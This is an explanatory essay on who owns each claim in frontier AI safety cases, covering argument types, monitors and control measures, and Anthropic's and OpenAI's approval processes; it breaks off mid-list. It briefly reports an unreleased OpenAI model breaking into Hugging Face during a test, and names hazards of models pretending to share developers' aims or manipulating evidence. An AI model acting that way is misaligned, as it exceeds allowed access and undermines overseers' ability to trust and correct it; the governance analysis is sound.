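# Who is responsible for each claim in a frontier AI safety case

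## What is a safety case, and what does it mean to own a claim in it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method was formalized in the British nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026) and has since spread to aviation, rail, oil and gas, health care and self-driving cars. Since 2024, researchers and some AI companies have tried to apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

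Before safety cases, engineers in energy and transport mostly showed that a system was safe by following set design rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach because the rules did not push developers to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole. With a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it is safe. Besides listing the tests the system passed, the developer must explain why those results show that it is safe. Safety cases have since spread, and most practitioners believe they are effective, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they are.

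A safety case for an AI model contains many claims, and different people are responsible for them. One team tests for dangerous abilities, another builds the software that detects misuse, and a third secures the servers. If a claim turns out to be false, somebody has to notice, correct it and work out what else depended on it. The claim owner is the one named role accountable for a claim being true, supported and up to date.

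### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. "The model cannot write working malware" is a claim in this sense, but "we take safety seriously" is not. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. The argument, which is the easiest part to leave out, is the rule by which a reader infers the claim from the evidence.

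Suppose a company gives its model 200 laboratory problems and the model fails most of them. The company uses this result as evidence for the claim that the model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. To connect the evidence to the claim, someone must argue that the problems are no harder than the real work, that the testers drew out the model's full ability, and that next month's software tools will not raise its score. A reader who doubts any of these arguments can accept every test result and still reject the claim.

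Engineers usually draw the structure of a safety case as a diagram, in one of two notations. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) has a box for each of the three. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has rectangles for claims, called goals, and parallelograms for the strategies that justify them, with references to data or results, called solutions, at the bottom. CAE uses "argument" for a single link between a claim and what supports it, while GSN uses it for the whole hierarchy from the evidence up to the objective.

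A safety case also needs an objective, which states how safe is safe enough, and a scope, which states the conditions under which the argument holds. Buhl and colleagues illustrate both with an imaginary model that anyone can use through a free online account. They count the risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The scope covers a year of expected improvement in prompting and in scaffolding, the software that developers wrap around a model, and a set amount of further training. Beyond those limits, the developer must write a new safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the period of deployment in its own example. Neither number is a recommendation, and the two harms are defined differently, but the numbers differ by a factor of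 thousands. Someone must be responsible for choosing the number before anyone is made responsible for a test.

### How the top claim breaks down

The claim "Releasing this model does not cause unacceptable risk" is too broad to test. Clymer and colleagues advise developers to break it down into concrete outcomes that must not occur. They also advise developers to justify separately their assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines.

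Which smaller claims the top claim needs will depend on the model. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treats its three models of July 2026 as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. High is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for stronger safeguards. For a model with that profile, a claim of missing capability can deal with one of the three risks, and something else has to deal with the other two. A simplified tree might run as follows:

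- Top claim: releasing this model does not cause unacceptable risk.
  - The model lacks a dangerous capability: it cannot greatly speed up AI research.
    - The test tasks are no harder than the real work.
    - The testers drew out the model's full ability.
    - The model will not gain the ability after release, through new tools or further training.
  - A monitor catches misuse or misbehaviour involving the dangerous capabilities that the model does have.
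    - The monitor raises an alarm even when a user, or the model, tries to hide what is going on.
    - Staff or automatic systems respond before the harm grows too large.
  - The weights are secure.
    - Outsiders cannot copy them.
    - No insider can copy them alone.

The first branch follows the standard structure that Clymer and colleagues give for such claims. The second resembles a potential claim that OpenAI lists under "usage monitoring", that where a model does assist with a harmful task, automated and human checks stop the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. Evidence for the third would include the controls in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, such as encryption, detailed logs and a requirement that several people approve access.

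Some branches depend on others, although they look independent on paper. The monitoring claim depends on the security claim because a thief who has copied the weights can run the model without monitoring. The capability claim should still hold after a theft if it is true in the strong sense that Clymer and colleagues intend, meaning that the model stays harmless even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.

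Small doubts about individual claims also add up. Clymer and colleagues let developers attach a probability to each claim and combine them. Suppose a release is safe only if all three branches hold, and the company is 95% confident in each. If the branches are independent, its confidence in the top claim is about 86%. Even if all three owners do their jobs well, there is roughly a one-in-seven chance that at least one branch fails, and none of them would see that figure by looking only at their own branch. The top claim therefore needs an owner too, whose job includes checking how the branches fit together.

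### Four kinds of argument

Much of the AI work on safety cases begins with the 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues, which sorts the possible arguments into four types.

- Inability: the AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- Control: the system cannot cause a catastrophe given the measures around it, such as monitoring.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
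- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models grew stronger. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains that the first two types eventually stop working because both need the model's capabilities to stay below some level. A control argument, for example, assumes that the red team (people who attack a system to test it) can think of attacks at least as good as the model's own. That assumption becomes hard to defend once the model rivals human experts.

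The first branch of the tree above is an inability argument, and the other two together make a control argument. The tree has no trustworthiness argument, though companies already appeal to trustworthiness. OpenAI, for example, lists "value alignment" and "instruction alignment" among the claims it might make about a model that could cause harm by itself.

The type of argument affects who can sensibly own the claim. A testing team can gather most of the evidence for an inability argument. Evidence of trustworthiness comes partly from how the company trained the model, which the people who built it know best. In a deference argument, an AI system produces the evidence, and it cannot be held responsible for it the way an employee can. Anthropic foresees in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that AI systems will do much of the research behind its risk assessments once they can automate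 AI development, and it recommends that analysts then consider whether those systems have manipulated key evidence.

### What safety engineers think AI researchers get wrong

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, come from law and the older field of safety assurance. They think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. If so, the good record of safety cases elsewhere is no reason to trust the ones written for AI.

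Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of AI safety cases. In established practice, a safety case starts with the first design decisions and continues until the system is taken out of use. Most AI safety cases focus on deployment, and the developer's main argument is often that it looked for problems and found none. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. Engineers test engine parts by firing birds at them, but this is one step among many, and an engine is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development. Equivalent steps for AI would include filtering weapons-related material out of the training data or, before anyone builds a new design whose reasoning people cannot read, weighing its danger.

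A second complaint is that some safety cases don't argue from their evidence to their claims. In one published template, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Feakins and colleagues also object to concepts borrowed from safety engineering, such as the "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues recommend reviewing one alongside each safety case. Engineers originally proposed risk cases as a replacement for safety cases, and authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Clymer and colleagues also suggest turning safety cases into fixed standards where appropriate, which Feakins and colleagues think defeats the purpose of a flexible method. The danger in all of this is what engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

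The complaint about timing is fair to much of this literature, but less so to Buhl and colleagues, who describe the safety case as a living document that developers should sketch before training begins. The aircraft comparison also has limits. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers build an aircraft to a specification, whereas AI developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it. However careful their earlier decisions were, AI developers will have to rely more on testing at the end than engine makers do. Feakins and colleagues allow for this in their worked example, which covers two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. They give separate evidence for each hazard from development, deployment and the period after release.

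Both complaints bear on ownership. If a claim depends on choices made in training, its owner needs some say over training, months before there is a product to release. And if no argument connects the test results to the executives' decision, nobody owns that inference, even though the testers can vouch for their results and the executives for their decision.

### What companies publish instead

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute write in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI. Open questions include how to word the top claim and how far to rely on capability tests. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that companies should not try to write safety cases, because they have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should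 concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is largely a way of collecting evidence about risk, from the start of development onwards.

Companies do have frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on when and how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system. A safety case must also justify the framework by explaining why a model that stays within the framework's limits is safe enough.

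Several kinds of document apply these frameworks to models. A system card accompanies a model's launch and describes the model's tests and safeguards. The GPT-5.6 system card contains claims that could be used unchanged in a safety case, such as the finding that none of the models reaches the High threshold in AI self-improvement.

Two internal reports underlie OpenAI's system cards. The Capabilities Report contains the results of automated tests and anything that should affect their interpretation. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each to a safeguard, and describes how well the safeguards work, what risk remains and where the information is limited. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. OpenAI's description of the reports doesn't say who writes them.

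Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, drafted by internal experts. It covers all of the company's released models and some that it uses only internally. It describes how they might cause catastrophe, the test evidence, the safeguards, the remaining risk and why the benefits justify that risk. Of all these documents it is probably the closest to a safety case, because it has to reach an overall conclusion. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy came closer still, since it required an "affirmative case" about misaligned goals for any model that crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold. But Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and more subjective than it liked, and it published a Sabotage Risk Report on the model anyway. The current policy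 lists a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not follow among its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to meet alone.

OpenAI also prepares a Safety and Security Model Report for models that fall under Californian and European rules. Under its governance framework, the company records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Those conditions in effect set the scope of the claim that the risk is acceptable. The next step would be to decide who is responsible for watching for them.

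### Five roles behind the word "responsible"

The companies' documents use the word "responsible" for different duties. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for implementing the policy. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group is responsible for assessing whether safeguards are sufficient, and a legal entity, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with Californian law. None of these is the duty to answer for a particular claim.

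A safety case might claim that a monitor catches misuse before it does serious harm. The engineers who build and test the monitor are evidence producers. The claim owner is accountable for the claim itself, including when someone finds a way past the monitor. A reviewer, who had no part in producing the claim, looks for flaws in it. The approver, a person or a body, decides whether the release goes ahead. The monitor will miss some misuse even when it works as designed. This is part of the residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and the risk acceptor is the person who formally accepts it.

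Safety engineers often call this last person the "risk owner", a term easily confused with "claim owner". Feakins and colleagues describe the risk owner as choosing between accepting a risk and spending more to reduce it. In British practice, the risk owner may stop reducing the risk when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. The risk owner is weighing cost against benefit, and can do this well while relying on a false claim. The approver and the risk acceptor may be the same person, but it is harder to defend having the claim owner also act as reviewer.

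Managers in many industries assign such duties with a RACI chart, a table with tasks down the side, people along the top and letters in the cells to mark each person's role. The responsible person does the work, the accountable person answers for the result, consulted people give advice beforehand, and informed people hear about it. Several people may be responsible for a task, but only one may be accountable. That rule suits claims well, because two owners can each assume the other has checked. The rest of the chart fits less well, because it was made for tasks, which end, whereas a claim can become false long after the work on it has ended.

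| Role in the safety case | Nearest RACI letter | What the letter leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claim owner | Accountable | The duty continues after release, for as long as anyone relies on the claim |
| Evidence producer | Responsible | Good test results do not make the claim true |
| Reviewer | Consulted | Advisers may have helped to write the claim, and nobody has to answer their objections |
| Approver | Accountable | The decision to release is a separate item from the claims beneath it |
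| Risk acceptor | None, or accountable | Accepting a risk is not a task that someone completes |

The most serious mismatch is in the reviewer's row, because the chart uses the same letter for asking a colleague for advice and asking someone outside the work to attack it. A company could fill in every cell correctly and still have nobody with the standing to call a claim wrong. It could also put a single "A" beside "release the model" and wrongly believe that it had assigned accountability for every claim behind that decision.

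The AI literature contains only modest guidance on this. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers assign roles, hire people with the right expertise, and commit to not deploying future generations of models until a safety case has passed internal review. They say different parts of the company should create, review and stress-test the safety case. In their sketch, a designated team writes it, an internal review team evaluates and approves it, and senior management makes the decision. They suggest dividing the work using the Three Lines Model, a common scheme that separates the teams running an activity, the staff who oversee its risks, and the internal auditors. They also warn that, as a reviewer, an ethics board may be more independent than an internal safety team but is likely to have less time and less hands-on knowledge of the models.

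All of this concerns the safety case as a whole. So does the AI Security Institute's diagram, in which a writer, a red team and a decision-maker pass along one document. Neither scheme assigns individual claims to individual people, or specifies who prevails when the writer and the reviewer cannot agree. Buhl and colleagues want the safety case revised after release, for example when a new jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) comes to light, but they assign that task only to "the developer".

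## Who has the final say under the labs' published frameworks?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what the company may do based on it. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides, normally on the advice of a committee called the Safety Advisory Group. Both companies describe these decisions in some detail in their frontier safety frameworks, but they write much less about who is responsible for each claim the decisions depend on.

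### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

Anthropic's approval process is built around the Risk Report, its regular account of the catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic sets out five steps in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026:

1. Internal subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report. The policy doesn't give their names, job titles or teams.
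2. Anthropic asks its staff to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders too. It may use the comments to improve the report.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report together with the comments. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, and they decide on any plans to develop or deploy models that follow from it.
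4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the staff comments to the Board of Directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to keep the company to its public mission.
5. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with the risks from other companies' models, the Board and the Trust must also approve the report.

The second step is useful because the comments accompany the report, so a criticism that the drafters rejected still reaches the chief executive and later the Board. However, the policy doesn't require anyone to answer it.

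In the third step, the same people decide whether the argument is sound and whether the company should act on it. An executive who wants to release a model has a reason to find the argument sound, so many safety engineers would have somebody else decide that first. At Anthropic, experts draft the assessment and staff comment on it, but nobody below the chief executive and the Officer has to formally conclude that it is adequate. These two are the approvers. They are also in effect the risk acceptors, though the policy doesn't use that term, because they decide knowing the remaining risk.

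A single approval also covers a lot of material. Anthropic's first Risk Report under its current policy, published in February 2026, covers several categories of catastrophic risk in roughly 100 pages, with an appendix on the security of model weights. The two approvers cannot have checked all of this themselves, so they have to rely on whoever wrote each part. The five steps don't include a sign-off by those writers.

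### Releases between two reports

Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model, and the reports can be six months apart. If a model released between reports is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish a separate analysis of it. The policy doesn't specify whether that analysis goes through the same five steps.

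Suppose Anthropic publishes a report in March and finishes a much stronger model in May. Unless the March approval already covers plans for the new model, its release needs approval from the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving such decisions. The chief executive and the Board would surely know about a launch of that size, but the policy doesn't clearly require the chief executive to approve it or anyone to notify the Board until the next full report, which could come as late as September.

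For models that Anthropic uses only internally, the next report must explain how the company made its decisions since the last report and whether they still appear reasonable given any new information. This is a sensible way to learn from a bad decision, but by then the model may have been in use for months.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic lists six duties for the Officer, who is a member of its staff, and adds that there may be others:

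- proposing updates to the policy when needed;
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the risk assessments;
- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
- overseeing the policy's implementation, including whether it has enough resources;
- receiving and dealing with reports of possible noncompliance;
- making judgment calls about how to interpret and apply the policy.

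Only the second of the Officer's six duties is a decision about a model. The other five concern the policy itself, so the Officer is the natural owner of the claim that Anthropic follows its own rules. That claim would have a place in a safety case, but it is separate from claims such as "the model cannot help a novice build a weapon" or "the monitor catches misuse", because a company can follow every procedure and still be wrong about its model.

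The duties also conflict somewhat, because the same person interprets the rules, approves decisions under them and hears complaints that someone has broken them. Anthropic partly addresses this by giving staff other people to complain to.

The policy requires the Officer and the chief executive to decide together and contains no tie-break, so it is unclear what happens if they disagree. On a literal reading, either could stop a release by withholding approval. But the Officer's veto would be weaker if the chief executive could replace the Officer, and the policy does not specify who can appoint or remove the Officer.

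The policy doesn't name the people in these posts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, lists Dario Amodei as chief executive. The website AI Productivity reports that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took over as the Officer from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, at the time of the policy's 2024 update. That is a secondary source and two years old, so it doesn't settle who holds the post in December 2026. It does show that Anthropic has chosen people who also held senior technical jobs, Kaplan as chief science officer and McCandlish as chief technology officer. They would have understood the evidence better than most outsiders could, but they also had a large stake in the models they were approving.

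### When Anthropic's Board and Trust must agree

The fifth step concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk. A company makes a marginal risk argument when it says its own model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. For example, if a rival already offers a model that can help a novice make a chemical weapon, the company could argue that releasing a model that gives the same help adds little risk, even though the total risk is high.

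Extra approval makes sense because any company can make this argument about its rivals, and executives who compete with those rivals are poorly placed to judge it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that all three said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Anthropic's marginal risk rule goes further by creating a power to refuse, but only for this kind of argument.

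Under version 3.4, Anthropic must include extra analysis in the report if it thinks the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk and justifies going ahead "partly" by marginal risk. The analysis covers how competitors' models and safeguards compare, how that comparison affected the assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The Board and the Trust need to approve the report only if marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision. The distinction between "partly" and a "major role" could cause trouble. GovAI wrote that partial reliance was enough to require Board and Trust approval under version 3.0.

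The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the role is major. But interpreting the policy is one of the Officer's duties, and the Officer and the chief executive both have the report at that point, so the two of them will probably make the decision, which determines whether they need permission.

Outside this case, the Board and the Trust have no stated power to refuse a Risk Report. A board can ordinarily instruct its chief executive, whatever a safety policy says, but this policy doesn't otherwise require a release to wait for the Board's approval. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could require board sign-off before deploying models above a certain capability level. It thought this would cost relatively little and make the company more accountable. But under the present rule, an extremely capable model needs no Board approval if Anthropic's case for it rests on strong safeguards, even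 if those safeguards are new and hard to test.

The Trust gained some other powers in April 2026. According to Anthropic's record of changes, it can now request an external review of a Risk Report, it must approve the choice of reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. These powers help the Trust get information but don't let it stop a release. The Board has become less directly involved with the evidence over time. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a more general case about each model's capabilities, explaining that its best tests changed too often for the Board to approve them in advance.

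The Trust's veto over marginal risk arguments is not entirely secure either. The chief executive and the Officer propose changes to the policy, and the Board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. Under that wording, the Board could hear the Trust's objections and still remove the requirement for its approval. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, so another amendment is a realistic possibility. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's October filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If that power extends to decisions under the policy, they could override the Trust's refusal to approve a marginal risk argument.

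Anthropic has also promised to delay development in some circumstances, but its policy gives no role the final say. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at the frontier have strong safety measures and it hasn't yet matched them. Both promises depend on a judgment about other companies, which the policy assigns only to "we".

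### OpenAI's committee and its chief executive

OpenAI separates advice from decision more clearly than Anthropic does. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and makes recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone they designate, makes the final decision. The Safety and Security Committee of the Board oversees the process.

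OpenAI Leadership appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which Leadership can renew. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and OpenAI expects the role to rotate. The framework doesn't name any of these people.

Some of the group's work starts before there is a model to test. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and set the thresholds at which OpenAI must act. Later decisions about a model depend on those thresholds. The group also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a particular model.

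Once test results are available, the group can determine that the model has crossed a capability threshold, determine that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group then reviews the safeguards. It can recommend deployment if it is confident in them, ask for more evidence that they work, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release if it finds them insufficient. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still dealing with the risk.

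The recommendation then goes to Leadership, which can accept or reject it. OpenAI makes Leadership responsible for "accepting any residual risks" and for deciding whether to deploy. The chief executive or the delegate is therefore both the risk acceptor and the approver, and OpenAI says this more explicitly than Anthropic does. Leadership also controls the resources for carrying out the framework, including any further work on safeguards.

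The Safety Advisory Group cannot hold up a release by refusing to make a recommendation. Under the framework, Leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group has no power to "filibuster". There is a fair reason for this rule, since a committee that can delay indefinitely has a veto that nobody granted it, and its members might use it to avoid a difficult decision. But as written, the rule lets Leadership act without the group whenever it chooses, even if the group has not delayed. The rule doesn't seem to be meant mainly for emergencies, since the framework has a separate fast track for urgent risks.

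Under OpenAI's framework, a model with High capability must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. The Safety Advisory Group is responsible for assessing whether they do. If the group finds the safeguards insufficient and the chief executive releases the model anyway, OpenAI may have broken its own rule, or the chief executive may simply have reached a different view of what is sufficient, which the power to make "all final decisions" allows. The framework doesn't specify whose assessment counts, and if it is the chief executive's, the rule constrains the chief executive very little.

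OpenAI has checks that would make such a decision visible. It documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The Board's committee can review decisions and require reports from Leadership. Most importantly, the Board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action. Anthropic's policy gives its Board no equivalent power. However, OpenAI can go ahead with any release without waiting for its Board, whereas Anthropic must get its Board's approval first in the marginal risk cases.

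OpenAI and Anthropic also handle arguments about competitors differently. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's framework sets these conditions without requiring the Board's approval, whereas Anthropic involves more people in the decision. OpenAI's conditions would be the stronger protection if someone independent checked that they were met, but the framework leaves this to OpenAI's ordinary chain of decision-makers. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses safeguards.

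OpenAI uses the same process to change the framework itself. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and Leadership decides. The chief executive could therefore change a rule without first asking the Board, although the Board could reverse the change afterwards. At Anthropic, the Board has to approve changes to the policy.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

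OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves the approval chain in place and refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how decisions are made.

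Its section on responsibility assigns duties to legal entities. Besides OpenAI OpCo LLC in California, it makes OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance in the European Union, where its directors "exercise systemic risk oversight". This gives another board an oversight role, but the document doesn't say whether the Irish directors could stop a release in Europe that the chief executive in San Francisco had approved.

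The document is more specific about who may propose changes to it. The list includes the Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership and five named posts: Head of Safety Systems, Head of Preparedness, Chief Information Security Officer, Chief Compliance Officer and General Counsel. Holders of these posts could own claims. The Chief Information Security Officer, for instance, would be an obvious choice to own the claim that nobody can steal the weights. But the document gives them only the right to propose amendments. The legal department runs the amendment process, and two boards see material changes "for oversight". The section titled "Update and approval process" does not specify who approves changes.

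The two frameworks also define severe harm differently. In the *Preparedness Framework*, harm is severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a cyberattack caused $5 billion in damage, a claim that the safeguards prevent severe harm could be true under the first definition and false under the second. Whoever accepts the residual risk needs to know which definition the claim uses.

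### The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two events prompted the rewrite. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI also found that Astra, another model then in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High.

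OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared the next version. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) also describes a new rule under which a process that sets off a monitoring alert is stopped unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. For this decision, work stops by default and somebody has to justify continuing. Release decisions under version 2 have no such default, because the chief executive can approve a release even if the Safety Advisory Group has not finished its assessment.

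In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It also promised to halt further development of any model with Critical cybersecurity capability until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Version 2 describes safeguards only for High models. On 1 September 2026, before the update had arrived, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, a judgment OpenAI made under the existing framework. The same post has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. By 26 October, OpenAI had a system card for the model, now called GPT-6 Astra.

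OpenAI set out the safeguards for its first Critical model in a post about that model, while it was still rewriting its general rules. It may have decided on those safeguards carefully. But if a company writes the standard for a model that is already waiting for release, it is harder for outsiders to tell whether the standard was written to fit the model. It would help to know who approved the standard, separately from who approved the release.

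Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that the company should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. Adopting this requirement would be a substantial change, because under version 2, OpenAI makes most of its decisions just before deployment. Somebody would have to approve a training run, and the claims supporting that approval would need owners months earlier than they do now.

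The rewritten framework does not appear to have been published. OpenAI's *Safety* page, which lists the company's recent safety posts, includes an updated Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave) and several other documents dated between 7 October and 9 November 2026, but no new *Preparedness Framework*. Version 2 therefore appears to still be in force. The changes that eWeek reported in August concern monitoring, network access and permissions, so there is no particular reason to expect the new version to alter the roles of the Safety Advisory Group or Leadership.

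### Who owns the claims?

Both frameworks name the roles that make decisions, but they seldom name a role responsible for keeping a claim true afterwards. For example, Anthropic promises that its safeguards will continue to match the description in its latest Risk Report, or that it will track and report any noteworthy changes. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. These are the duties a claim owner would have, but both documents assign them to "we" rather than to a specific role.

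This matters most when a claim fails slowly. If a monitor misses a little more misuse each month, the chief executive may never face a clear point at which to make a decision. Someone has to watch the monitor's performance and be responsible for raising the problem. An engineer may well be doing this at both companies, but the frameworks don't require it.

The Safety Advisory Group is the clearest exception within the frameworks. It determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, and a safety case would contain both claims. But the group would be a poor owner for them. Its members serve for a year at a time, so those who judged a safeguard sufficient may have left while the model is still in use. The group also reviews reports that other staff prepare, and if it owned the claims in them, it would be checking its own work.

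A more promising exception comes from outside the frameworks. In August 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had separate research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). This comes close to giving each capability claim an owner, but OpenAI disclosed the arrangement in a reply to a journalist and didn't say what the leaders are accountable for.

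The companies have good reasons to leave employees' names out of a public policy. People change jobs, and some might face harassment if their names were attached to decisions about weapons or cyberattacks. These reasons don't apply to job titles. OpenAI has already published five relevant titles to say who may suggest an amendment, and it could use the same titles to say who answers for the security of the weights or the accuracy of a capability test. Both companies may also have internal documents that assign each claim to somebody.

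The evidence here comes from two companies. GovAI counted ten other companies with similar frameworks, and some may assign responsibility in more detail. The table below compares how Anthropic and OpenAI make their main decisions. In every row, the documents give a role or body rather than a person's name.

| Decision | Who drafts or proposes | Who advises | Who approves | Who can refuse or reverse | What the document leaves unnamed |
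|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Risk Report and the plans that follow from it | Internal subject experts | Staff, and usually outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either approver, on a literal reading | The experts' roles |
| Anthropic: Risk Report in which marginal risk plays a major role | Internal subject experts | Staff, and usually outside experts | Chief executive, Officer, Board and Trust | The Board or the Trust, as well as either executive | The experts' roles, and who decides that the role is "major" |
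| Anthropic: change to the policy | Chief executive and Officer | The Trust | Board | Board | Nothing |
| OpenAI: deployment under the *Preparedness Framework* | Not stated | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | The Board can reverse the decision | The authors of the reports, and the delegate's role |
| OpenAI: change to the *Preparedness Framework* | Not stated | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | The Board can reverse the decision | Who may propose a change |
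| OpenAI: change to the *Frontier Governance Framework* | Five named posts, the Safety Advisory Group or executive leadership | Legal department, which also runs the process | Not stated | Two boards oversee material changes, with no stated veto | The approver |

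## Who owns the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's gives a single owner to the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Testers produce the scores, and someone more senior decides what they mean. The claim needs an owner because it can affect which safeguards a model is released with. For example, if OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concludes that a model is below the High threshold, it can recommend no further action, and OpenAI may then release the model without the safeguards it requires for High models.

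### From a threat model to a judgement

Suppose OpenAI wants to claim that a new model is below the High threshold for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches that threshold if it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The comparison is with the tools available in 2021. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI describes five steps for testing such a claim:

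1. OpenAI develops a threat model, which the Safety Advisory Group approves. The framework doesn't specify who writes it.
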